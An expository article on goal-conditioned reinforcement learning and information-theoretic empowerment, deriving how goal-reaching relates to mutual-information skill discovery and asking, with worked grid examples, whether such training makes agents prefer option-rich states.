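# Does training an agent to reach many goals make it seek to keep its options open?

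## What does it mean to say that an agent maximizes its options?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Most such agents learn one task, but in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, designers train a single agent on many. At the start of each attempt, the agent receives a goal, such as a position for a robot's gripper or a square on a map, and it earns reward for getting there. Designers can then use the same agent for goals that nobody chose in advance.

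A separate line of research leaves out goals. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent could affect its own future from where it is. An agent that maximizes empowerment moves toward places with many open options and avoids dead ends.

The objectives of reaching goals and maximizing options share a good deal of mathematics, although they seem to call for opposite behavior, since reaching a goal usually means giving up the alternatives. An informal argument also connects them. An agent that has to be ready for any goal would do well to stay where many goals are close. Whether training on many goals produces an agent that prefers to keep its options open depends heavily on what "options" and "prefers" mean, and both words can be defined fairly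 exactly.

### States, policies and goals

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and produces a numerical reward. The probabilities of each new state and reward depend only on the present state and action. This is the Markov property, and it requires the state to include everything about the past that still matters. Some states are absorbing, meaning that every action there leads back to the same state. A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that the agent picks action $a$ in state $s$.

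The agent's task is to maximize the discounted sum of its future rewards, in which a reward that arrives $k$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^{k-1}$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it arrives on the next step, 0.9 if it arrives in two steps and 0.81 if it arrives in three. The value of a state under a given policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onward.

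Goal-conditioned training needs two additions. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, with the goal $g$ as a second input, and something has to determine which goals come up in training. That something is a probability distribution $p(g)$, the goal prior. *Breadcrumbs to the Goal* (2023) gives the objective in about its barest form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\left[ P_{\pi_g}(s_T = g) \right]$$

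The objective is to maximize the agent's average success rate over randomly drawn goals, where success means being at the goal at the last step $T$. The goals need not be complete states of the world. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025) lists the goal space separately from the set of states, which allows goals that specify only a few features of the scene, such as the position of a gripper.

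This formula scores each attempt only against that attempt's goal, so it doesn't reward the agent for outcomes it could have reached instead.

### Measuring options in bits

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of Othello, where strategy improved greatly when players discovered "mobility", the number of moves open to a player in a given position. Other things being equal, more mobility is better. In their view, money in a bank account and a chimpanzee's rank in its group are useful for a similar reason, because both bring more options. But counting available actions is a crude way to measure options, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore use information theory, which deals with both problems.

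The basic quantity there is entropy, the average uncertainty about a random outcome before anyone observes it:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x)$$

Its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and ten have about 3.32. An outcome that is certain has none. Mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about one variable falls when one learns another:

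$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. If $X$ completely determines $Y$, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information equals the entropy of $Y$. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, the mutual information is zero.

Engineers apply this to communication channels. A sender picks a signal $X$ and a receiver observes $Y$. The channel fixes how signals turn into observations, including any noise, but the sender is free to decide how often to use each signal. The capacity of the channel is the mutual information under the best such decision. Klyubin and his coauthors treated the agent as sender and receiver at once. Its signal is a sequence of $n$ actions, and what it receives is the state of its own sensor when the sequence is over:

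$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent could put into the world through its next $n$ actions and then read back through its sensors. An agent with no control over what it senses has zero empowerment. The 2005 formula does not distinguish between starting states. *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), by the same three researchers, also covers a version that gives each state its own value, $\mathfrak{E}(s)$, so that states can be compared.

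Empowerment counts only effects that the agent can perceive. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any result, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon notices it firing. Because the formula takes a maximum, empowerment also doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that empowerment belongs to the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, so a policy can increase an agent's empowerment only by taking it to states that have more. An agent that always turns left has the same empowerment at a crossroads as one that tries every road. Some researchers, including Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, therefore call this potential empowerment, to distinguish it from the effective empowerment that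 a particular set of behaviors realizes.

In a deterministic world, where each action sequence leads to exactly one end state, all this reduces to counting. Salge, Glackin and Polani's survey *Empowerment* (2013) gives the derivation. Once the actions are known, no uncertainty about the end state remains, so $H(S \mid A) = 0$ and the mutual information is simply $H(S)$, the entropy of the end state. What is left is to make that entropy as large as possible. Entropy over $k$ outcomes is greatest when all of them are equally likely, and the agent can always arrange this: for each of the $k$ reachable states it picks one action sequence that leads there, and it uses each of these sequences with probability $1/k$. The entropy is then

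$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \log_2 k$$

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach, counting each state once no matter how many routes lead to it.

### A start, a hub and four rooms

For example, an agent might start at $s$ on a small map. From there it can enter room $g_1$ or room $g_2$, or step to a hub $h$. From the hub it can enter any of four rooms, $g_1$ to $g_4$. It cannot wait at the start or at the hub, and once it enters a room, every action keeps it there. Every move succeeds, and the agent can sense where it is.

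| The agent stands at | Possible next states | One-step empowerment | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| start $s$ | $g_1$, $g_2$, $h$ | $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits | 2 bits |
| hub $h$ | $g_1$, $g_2$, $g_3$, $g_4$ | $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits | 2 bits |
| any room | the same room | $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits | 0 bits |

One-step empowerment is highest in the hub and lowest in the rooms. An agent rewarded only for one-step empowerment would go from the start to the hub and, if the rules allowed it, stay there for good. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) similarly describes an agent that seeks out the places from which it can reach the largest number of different futures within the number of steps it plans ahead.

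The last column shows that which state has the most options depends on the horizon, or how many steps ahead we look. In two steps the agent can get from the start to any of the four rooms, so the start also has 2 bits and the hub no longer has an advantage.

Noise also affects empowerment. Suppose the doors at the hub were faulty and sent the agent into a random room whatever it chose. All four rooms would still be possible next states, but knowing the action would no longer help predict the room. The full 2 bits of uncertainty would remain, so empowerment at the hub would be zero. Empowerment counts only outcomes that the agent can bring about on purpose, and "reachable" should be understood in that sense.

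The capacity does not depend on how an agent actually chooses its actions. Suppose the doors are repaired and an agent at the hub enters $g_1$ half of the time, $g_2$ a quarter of the time, and $g_3$ and $g_4$ an eighth of the time each. The mutual information between its actions and its next state is 1.75 bits, but the empowerment of the hub is still 2 bits.

### From options to goals

Empowerment is defined without goals, so it doesn't by itself measure how good a state is for pursuing them. A state's average goal value does measure this. It is the value that an optimal agent could obtain from that state when pursuing a goal, averaged over the goals, with each goal weighted by its probability under the goal prior. (A close relative is POWER, which Alexander Turner and colleagues defined as a normalized average of optimal value over reward functions.) Average goal value changes when the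 goal prior changes or when a goal takes longer to reach, but one-step empowerment doesn't.

Empowerment can easily rise without making any goal easier to reach. Suppose room $g_1$ has a dial with sixteen settings, the agent can turn it to any setting in one step, and no goal involves the dial. One-step empowerment in $g_1$ rises from 0 to 4 bits, twice that of the hub, but the room is as useless as before for reaching $g_2$, $g_3$ or $g_4$. It is harder to say how often this happens outside constructed cases. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment in random one-step environments with a score for how reliably a person could attain each goal in a family. The measures were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only about half the time, even though the environments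 were built to exclude irrelevant features like the dial.

The hope that empowerment nevertheless serves goals in general predates these results. Salge and his coauthors open their survey by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle in sight and without thinking through the futures in which it might help. Being prepared seems to be good in itself, or at least a good proxy for something. From this they formulated the AI Empowerment Hypothesis, which holds that a drive towards empowerment, though it contains no task, produces behavior that helps with a range of goals. They wrote that no work up to then amounted to a conclusive argument for it. They also noted that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to the state somebody wants it to reach if that state has low empowerment.

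On the rooms map, the exception covers every goal, at least if the goals are the four rooms, each of which has 0 bits of empowerment. Maximizing empowerment would bring the agent to the hub but wouldn't then help it choose a door. If it helps at all, it helps by putting the agent in the right place before the goal is known. Ji and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for small discrete worlds and give cases in which it fails, but they still describe the matter as a longstanding open question.

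Salge's hypothesis is that seeking options makes goals easier to reach. The question about training is the reverse, whether practice on many goals leads an agent to prefer having options. Answering yes to one would not settle the other. Options may well be useful for reaching many goals, but an agent could still learn to reach those goals without developing a tendency to seek options.

### Three claims in one sentence

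The claim that goal-conditioned training makes agents maximize their options could mean any of three things, and discussions easily shift from one meaning to another.

The claim that an agent maximizes its options may be a mathematical claim about its training objective. *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formally connects the goal-conditioned training objective to the mutual information in the definition of empowerment. Whether this derivation is correct doesn't depend on how any trained agent behaves, and on its own it predicts very little about which action an agent will take.

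The claim may instead be that trained agents pass through high-option states on the way to most of their goals. Whether this holds depends on the layout of the world. On the rooms map, an agent with the goal $g_3$ or $g_4$ has to go through the hub. With the goal $g_1$ or $g_2$ and a discount factor of 0.9, it does better to go directly, since a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 1 by the direct door and 0.9 through the hub. If all four rooms are equally likely as goals, an optimal agent therefore visits the hub in half of its attempts. These visits don't show that the agent values the hub itself, because it goes there only when it has no other way to reach its goal.

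The strongest reading is that trained agents want options for their own sake. An agent wants options in this sense if it chooses a state because many outcomes stay reachable from it, even when that serves its present goal less well. The agent need not feel anything. On the map, an agent with the goal $g_1$ would show this by stepping to the hub even though it gives up a tenth of its reward. Trips to $g_3$ are not evidence for or against this reading.

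Designers can deliberately train such an agent. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) does so by training a second policy whose reward is the estimated empowerment of the states it visits. A warning in Sutton and Barto's chapter applies to rewards of this kind. A chess program, they write, should be rewarded only for winning. If it is also rewarded for subgoals such as taking pieces, it may find a way to take pieces but lose the game. A program rewarded only for winning will also take many pieces, but not when doing so would lose the game. Goal-conditioned training is like rewarding only the win, because it rewards the agent only for reaching its goal. If an agent trained this way came to prefer the hub, it would have done so without being explicitly rewarded for being there.

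## Why is goal-reaching mathematically a form of empowerment maximization?

Suppose somebody watches an agent on the rooms map without knowing which goal it received. If the agent reliably reaches its goal, the observer can tell the goal from the room where the agent ends up, but if it wanders at random, the observer learns nothing about the goal from that room. So an agent that reaches its goals also transmits information about them. Jongwook Choi and colleagues turned this into an exact statement about training objectives in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

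### From mutual information to a reward

The derivation starts with a slightly more general agent, whose policy $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ receives a code $z$ drawn at random from a distribution $p(z)$. A goal is one kind of code. Another is a number from 1 to 50 that means nothing until training attaches a behavior to it. Researchers call the behavior that goes with one code a skill. Let $Z$ be the code and $S$ a state that the agent visits while following it. (Choi and colleagues count all the states along the way. The examples below count only the last one, which leaves the algebra unchanged.)

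Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also measure it from the observer's side, as the amount by which seeing the state reduces uncertainty about the code:

$$I(Z;S) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

The average is over codes drawn from the prior and the states that the policy then visits. The posterior $p(z \mid s)$, the probability that the code was $z$ given that the agent is in $s$, is hard to compute because it depends on how often every other code leads to the same state. An exact calculation would have to sum over all possible trajectories for all codes, which is infeasible in a large world.

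The way around this is to replace the posterior with a guess $q(z \mid s)$, which can be any probability distribution over codes for each state. The replacement changes the result by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid s)\big)\right] \ge 0$$

The quantity on the right is an average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Therefore

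$$I(Z;S) \ge \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\right]$$

David Barber and Felix Agakov derived this variational bound in 2003, and Mohamed and Rezende later used it to estimate empowerment over sequences of actions. A bad guess can only make the right-hand side too low.

The right-hand side is also an average over the states the agent visits, so it has the form of an ordinary reinforcement learning objective. Designers can give the agent a reward of $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$ and use any standard algorithm to maximize it. The reward is high in states from which an observer using $q$ would guess the code correctly. Designers can also improve $q$ by supervised learning on pairs of codes and visited states, and most methods of this kind alternate between training the policy and training $q$.

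### Fixing the guess

Ordinary goal training is what remains if nobody trains the guess. Let the codes be goals in the same space as the states, such as positions on a plane, and let the guess be a Gaussian centred on the agent's current state, with a fixed spread $\sigma$:

$$q(z \mid s) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, s,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

An observer who uses this $q$ always assumes that the agent was aiming for somewhere near where it is now. In $d$ dimensions the logarithm of the Gaussian is

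$$\log q(z \mid s) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert z - s\rVert^2 - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

and the bound becomes

$$I(Z;S) \ge -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - s\rVert^2 + \left[H(Z) - \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)\right]$$

The bracket contains only the prior and $\sigma$, and the policy can't change either of them. The policy that maximizes this bound is therefore the one that minimizes the average squared distance to the goal, which is a standard reward in goal-conditioned training. (The main text of the paper drops the factor of one half and the appendix keeps it. It makes no difference to which policy is best.)

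The argument also works for rewards that count only success or failure. Take the four rooms as equally likely goals, and let $q$ give probability 0.9 to the room where the agent ends up and 1/30 to each of the others. If the agent's success rate is $P$, the bound in bits is

$$2 + P\log_2 0.9 + (1-P)\log_2\tfrac{1}{30} \approx -2.907 + 4.755\,P$$

This bound increases linearly with $P$, so maximizing the average success rate, the objective in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, is the same as maximizing the bound.

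### A second route, and why it runs only one way

We can reach the same conclusion without choosing a $q$, through Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose there are $N$ equally likely goals and the agent misses its goal in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts. The observer guesses that the goal was wherever the agent ended up. The observer is still uncertain whether this guess is right, which accounts for at most

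$$h(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

bits. When the guess is wrong, any of the other $N-1$ goals may have been the true one. That adds at most $\log_2(N-1)$ bits, but only in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. Subtracting both from the $\log_2 N$ bits of uncertainty at the start gives

$$I(Z;S) \ge \log_2 N - h(\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\log_2(N-1)$$

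With 16 goals and a success rate of 90%, Fano's formula gives a minimum of 4 − 0.47 − 0.39 = 3.14 bits out of a possible 4. The minimum is 3.88 bits at 99% and 1.05 bits at 50%. Fano's formula is the variational bound for a guess that gives probability $1-\varepsilon$ to the goal where the agent ended up and divides the rest equally among the other goals. On the rooms map with a success rate of 90%, both bounds are 1.37 bits.

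So a high success rate guarantees a lot of information, but an agent can transmit as much information as a perfect agent without ever reaching its goal. For example, an agent at the hub might go to $g_2$ when its goal is $g_1$, to $g_3$ when its goal is $g_2$, to $g_4$ when its goal is $g_3$, and to $g_1$ when its goal is $g_4$. It always goes to the wrong place, but an observer who knows this rule can always work out the goal, so the agent still transmits the full 2 bits.

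Mutual information depends on whether different codes have different results, not on which code has which result. In goal training, the fixed guess $q$ ties each code to its own goal, but a guess that can learn ties them less strictly. Choi and colleagues found a mild case of this when they let $q$ learn a linear map. Their agent was a point moving on a plane, and they scrambled its observations with a random linear transformation. Training recovered the two underlying directions of movement, but only up to rotation and reflection, so the code that a designer would read as "upper right" might well send the agent to the lower left.

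### How skill discovery arrived at the same formula

Researchers were using this bound to train reactive skills, with no goals specified, several years before Choi's derivation. In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) wanted to find the options an agent has in a given state, where an option is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. They counted two options as different only if they end in different states, so they maximized the mutual information between the option and the final state, with $\log q - \log p$ as the reward.

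In one test, an agent moved through a grid world with a 20% chance of being pushed in a random direction after each step. It received one of 30 equally likely codes, so its reward was $\log 30 + \log q$. This is close to $\log 30$ when $q$, the probability assigned to the correct code, is near 1, and very low when $q$ is near 0. The agent was given no target locations, but it learned to go to different small regions of the grid for different codes, in effect making up its own goals.

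These options could also react to events, whereas Klyubin's version of empowerment, like Mohamed and Rezende's, used sequences of actions fixed in advance. The difference was large in noisy worlds. In a grid of 25 by 25 squares with four rooms, Gregor and colleagues estimated that an agent with fixed sequences could reliably reach about 5 distinguishable states in 25 steps, while an agent that could react along the way could reach about 46. A goal-conditioned policy also reacts to the state, so it should be compared with the reactive version.

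The method explored poorly. When the agent reaches a new state, $q$ hasn't yet learned to associate any code with it, so the reward is low and the agent learns to stay away. The reward also shifted as $q$ changed, and training with neural networks failed unless the researchers held the reward fixed for periods. They proposed a second algorithm that used the actions themselves as codes, but *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (Kwon, 2020) showed that its reward is biased in random environments and can lead training to an inferior solution.

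The original method could also learn the prior $p(z)$ by choosing codes more often if they had earned high rewards. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) found in *Diversity is All You Need* that this is self-reinforcing, because codes that already do something distinctive are chosen more often and get more practice, while the others get hardly any. On a simulated two-legged runner, the agent was soon using only a handful of its skills. Their method, DIAYN, keeps the prior uniform, rewards the agent at every state instead of only the last, and adds a bonus for acting randomly. Without any task reward, it produced skills such as running forwards, running backwards and doing flips.

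The contrast in the choice of prior is less sharp than this suggests, because *Variational Intrinsic Control* also proposed a fixed prior and used one in its experiments, as *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018) points out. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) objects that a fixed prior abandons the original motivation for options, since such a prior doesn't depend on the state and training never reinforces it.

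In *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards*, Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele and colleagues (2018) introduced DISCERN, which again uses goals as the codes. Each goal is drawn from a store of the agent's past observations, such as screen images. They describe training as a cooperative game between an imitator, which sees the goal and acts for a fixed number of steps, and a teacher, which sees only the final state and must pick the goal out of a set of decoys. Under the bound, the reward would be $\log q$, but in practice they used the similarity between the final state and the goal in a learned representation, because this was less noisy and stayed between 0 and 1. DISCERN is thus goal training in which the agent also learns how to measure closeness to a goal.

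*Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) makes the code a unit vector $w$. The guess is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere, and its logarithm is $\phi(s)^\top w$ up to a constant, where $\phi(s)$ is a learned vector of features of the state. The reward for every code is then linear in the same features, so a linear regression on a few observed rewards from a real task gives the code to use. The method, VISR, trained on Atari games for 250 million steps without rewards and then for 100,000 steps with them, and reached human-level scores on 12 of the 57 games.

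Choi and colleagues group these methods into one family. Apart from extras such as DIAYN's bonus for random actions, the methods differ in the codes, the prior and the guess. The first row of the table below adds the method that started this line of work.

| Method | Code $z$ | Prior $p(z)$ | Guess $q(z \mid s)$ | What training adjusts in $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational Intrinsic Control | a label or a vector | learned or fixed | a model that looks at the first and last states | all of it |
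| DIAYN | one of a finite list of labels | uniform | a probability for each label | all of it |
| DISCERN | an earlier observation | uniform over a changing store | a choice among candidates by similarity | the representation that defines similarity |
| VISR | a direction | uniform over directions | von Mises–Fisher | the features of the state |
| ordinary goal training | a point in the state space | chosen by the designer | Gaussian centred on the state | nothing |

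If the methods belong together, a technique that works for one should work for the others. Choi and colleagues tested this with hindsight relabeling, a standard technique in goal training where the agent learns from a past attempt as if a state it reached had been its goal. For DIAYN, they replaced the original code with one drawn from $q$ at the final state. On a simulated humanoid with 200 codes, the share of codes that $q$ identified correctly rose from 34% to 77%. On an easy task, the two-legged runner with 10 codes, it fell from 96% to 93%. The technique seems to help mainly where the skills are hard to learn.

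Later methods differ in which mutual information they maximize. *Scaling Empowered Agents* sorts them by whether the code should be readable from a single step, from all the states visited, or from a future state. The derivation above applies most directly when the agent has to be at its goal at the end of the attempt or for as much of the attempt as possible.

### How loose the bound is

The gap between the bound and the true information is the average KL divergence from the derivation, so it depends on how well the guess fits what the agent does. On the rooms map, with the guess that gives 0.9 to the room where the agent ends up, a perfect agent transmits 2 bits and has a bound of 1.85, a gap of 0.15 bits. The agent that always picks the wrong room also transmits 2 bits, but its bound is −2.91, a gap of almost 5 bits. With this fixed guess, the bound is close to the true information for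 agents that reach their goals, but far below it for agents that transmit information in another way.

Choi and colleagues call the fixed Gaussian "a very loose bound" in general, because no part of it adapts. In *Learning Large Skillsets in Stochastic Settings with Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) argue that a narrow Gaussian can fit closely in a deterministic world once the agent is good at reaching goals, but can fit poorly in a random one. They built a world with four rooms in which, after every action, the agent jumps to the same position in a randomly chosen room. The agent can control only its position within the room, so the best skills are of the kind "go to the upper left of whichever room you are in". Each such skill can end in four separate places, which a Gaussian around the agent's present position can't represent.

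Ordinary goal training did poorly there. Whatever exact position in a room the agent was given as a goal, it just moved towards the side where that room lay. This kept the average distance to the goal small, but the agent used only the corners. Levy and his coauthors estimated its mutual information at 0.3 nats, against 5.1 for their own method. (A nat is about 1.44 bits, and 5.1 nats correspond to roughly 164 distinct skills.) These estimates are lower bounds and can be far too low. In one of the image-based tasks, the estimate for goal training was −2.6 nats, though mutual information can't be negative. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but we can see from the agent's movements, without the estimates, that it used only the corners.

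A learned guess can also be loose. Methods like DIAYN fit $q$ to the current policy and use it to evaluate changes to that policy. If a change sends the codes to new places, the old $q$ will identify them incorrectly and the reward will be low, even if the new skills are more varied. Levy and his coauthors instead fit a guess to each candidate policy before scoring it. The score then depends on the whole policy, so it can't serve as an ordinary reward for single steps. They therefore treat a complete set of network weights as one action and train a separate evaluator for every weight. This takes a lot of computation and requires a simulator of the environment.

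The best evidence that the tighter bound matters comes from a follow-up by the same researchers, *Representation Learning and Skill Discovery with Empowerment* (Levy, Allievi and Konidaris, 2025). They ran their method with and without fitting the guess to each candidate, keeping everything else the same. In a plain two-dimensional room, the method reached 8.0 nats with the fitting and 4.1 without it. In a task with an object to push, it reached 6.4 with the fitting and 2.8 without it.

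The tighter bound is still not a better objective for reaching goals. It would give the wrong-room agent its full 2 bits, since a guess fitted to that agent would decode the goal perfectly from its habit. The fixed guess accepts only one way of transmitting the goal, which makes the bound loose but also makes it useful for goal training. It also keeps the reward fixed, which Choi and colleagues credit for goal training being more stable than methods that learn $q$.

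### The prior stays fixed

Empowerment is calculated using the distribution of inputs that transmits the most information, but goal training doesn't search for that distribution. Warde-Farley and colleagues drop the entropy of the goals from their objective because neither the policy nor the guess can affect it. If the four rooms come up as goals with the same uneven frequencies as the hub agent's visits in the earlier example, even an agent that always reaches its goal transmits only 1.75 of the possible 2 bits.

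A fixed prior need not limit an agent whose skill codes have no preset meaning. Ji and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior over a continuous range of codes, a policy can reproduce any other distribution of skills by assigning a larger share of the codes to the skills it should use more often. A goal-conditioned agent can't reassign goals this way, because it loses reward whenever it treats the goal $g_1$ as if it meant $g_3$. Some methods do adjust the distribution of goals during training, but they need a separate procedure for it because the goal-reaching objective itself optimizes only the policy.

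## Which kind of empowerment does goal-reaching maximize?

An agent at the hub of the rooms map that always reaches its goal transmits 2 bits about that goal, the most that four goals allow. To do this, it walks into a room, where its empowerment is zero from then on. We can still say that this agent maximizes empowerment, even though it ends every attempt in one of the least empowered states on the map, if we separate the information an agent does send from the information it could send.

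Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (University of Hertfordshire, 2010), distinguishes empowerment, which ignores the agent's actual controller, from the actual information flow, which is what that controller sends. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) likewise describes empowerment as a "maximal potential causal flow".

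Some later papers use the term more loosely. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) uses "empowerment" as another name for methods that learn skills by maximizing mutual information. Ji and colleagues distinguish the two. They compare empowerment to a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, with control over which of many trails to take, and skill learning to a hiker who starts at the peak and uses that control to walk down one trail. An agent trained to reach goals is like the second hiker.

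### Definitions with discounted occupancy

The examples so far measured the agent's position after a fixed number of steps. The newer definitions use a discounted state occupancy instead, which covers all future steps at once:

$$d(x) = (1-\gamma)\left[P_1(x) + \gamma P_2(x) + \gamma^{2} P_3(x) + \dots\right]$$

Here $P_k(x)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $x$ after $k$ steps. The whole expression is the probability that the agent is in $x$ when it is stopped, if it starts in $s_0$, follows the skill with code $z$, and has a $1-\gamma$ chance of being stopped after each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent takes ten steps on average. If it starts at $s$ on the rooms map and its goal is $g_3$, it reaches the hub on its first step and is in $g_3$ from the second step on, so its occupancy is 0.1 at the hub and 0.9 in $g_3$.

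Let $S_+$ be the state in which the agent is stopped. The effective empowerment of a policy $\pi$ with codes drawn from $p$ is the mutual information between the code and that state:

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi, p, s_0) = I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0)$$

No maximum appears here. Effective empowerment describes what one particular set of skills achieves from one particular state. Potential empowerment is the most that any set of skills could achieve there:

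$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) = \max_{p}\,\max_{\pi}\; I^{\pi}(Z; S_+ \mid S_0 = s_0)$$

Unlike Klyubin's original formula, this one allows reactive skills. (Ji and colleagues fix $p$ to be uniform, but when the codes are goals it is useful to keep $p$ in view.)

There is also the policy that travels to states with high potential empowerment, written $\pi_{\text{pot}}$. It uses the potential as its reward, so it maximizes the expected value of this discounted sum over the states it visits:

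$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0) + \gamma\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_1) + \gamma^{2}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_2) + \dots$$

This policy receives no goal and no code. According to Capdepuy, when the agent is the only source of noise, it should move towards a highly empowered state and stop there. If something else pushes the agent away, it should go back.

The table gives both quantities on the rooms map for $\gamma = 0.9$, with a perfect goal-reacher and the four rooms as equally likely goals.

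| The agent stands at | Effective empowerment of the goal-reacher | Potential empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| start $s$ | 1.950 bits | 1.951 bits |
| hub $h$ | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| any room | 0 bits | 0 bits |

From the start state, the goal-reacher falls slightly short of 2 bits because an observer finds it at the hub 5% of the time and can't tell whether it is heading to $g_3$ or $g_4$. Discounting also breaks the tie between the start state and the hub that we saw with a two-step horizon.

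The values depend slightly on whether the present state is counted. The formula above starts with the next step, as in *Scaling Empowered Agents* and the paper by Bastankhah and colleagues. Ji and colleagues also count the present state, which carries no information because it is the same for every skill. On this map, this multiplies every value by $\gamma$, so the hub has 1.8 bits.

### Three things to maximize

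To maximize empowerment in every sense, an agent would have to optimize what it does for each goal, how often each goal comes up, and where it is when a goal arrives. Ordinary goal-conditioned training optimizes only the first of these.

Goal training increases even this part only through a lower bound, and it rewards only behavior that takes the agent to its own goal. On the rooms map, though, the table shows that a perfect goal-reacher gets within about a thousandth of a bit of the potential, both at the start and at the hub.

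The gap can be larger in other settings. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who write about a robot assisting a person with a goal, point out that a person pursuing one of $N$ goals needs at most $\log_2 N$ bits of control, however much is available. They split the gap between potential empowerment and transmitted information into control that the person's behavior doesn't use and influence unrelated to the goal, such as the effects of random actions. The second part is zero if the person always takes the same action given the same situation and goal.

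They also measured the gap in 50,000 random one-step states with eight actions and five possible outcomes, each a goal. Taking the best action for each goal transmitted 0.497 bits on average, or 85% of the 0.585 bits available. In a third of the states, two goals had the same best action, so an observer could not have used the outcome to tell which of the two the agent was pursuing.

#### How often each goal comes up

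Goal training takes the prior over goals as given, and a bad prior can make effective empowerment much lower than a state's options allow. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent uses all of them equally often, the mutual information between actions and outcomes is only about 0.05 nats. If it uses the one different action half the time, the mutual information is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the maximum for two outcomes. Likewise, if 97% of the training goals are in $g_1$ and 1% are in each of the other three rooms, a perfect goal-reacher at the hub has an effective empowerment of 0.24 bits, although its potential empowerment is still 2 bits.

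A uniform prior needn't be best either. Ji and colleagues construct a case with two skills and two final states. One skill always leads to the second state, and the other reaches the first state half of the time. The best distribution uses the unreliable skill in 40% of attempts and transmits 0.322 bits, against 0.311 for an even split. The difference is small, but an agent that chose its own goals by this criterion would try less often for the outcome it can't reliably produce, whereas a designer might well want it to practice that outcome more.

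Some methods do optimize the distribution over skills. The algorithm in *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) learns it together with the policy that carries out the skills, as one version of *Variational Intrinsic Control* did earlier. According to Bastankhah and colleagues, other methods fix the distribution because searching directly over distributions of policies is intractable.

#### Where the agent is when a goal arrives

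In ordinary training, each attempt begins in a state that the environment supplies, and the goal is there from the first step. The agent never has time without a goal in which it could move somewhere better. The objective then scores only whether it reaches the goal, so nothing in the objective depends on the potential empowerment of the state where it ends up. (This assumes that attempts are separate. If the next goal arrived wherever the last one had left the agent, it could gain something by stopping in a good place.)

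Scoring the goal-reacher on the reward for $\pi_{\text{pot}}$ shows how much the two objectives differ. A policy that seeks potential empowerment always goes from the start to the hub, and then has to enter a room because it can't stay at the hub. Its discounted total is 1.95 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.75. The goal-reacher goes through the hub only for $g_3$ and $g_4$, so its average total is 2.85. It could raise this total by always going through the hub, but it would then reach $g_1$ and $g_2$ a step later and lose a tenth of its reward for those goals.

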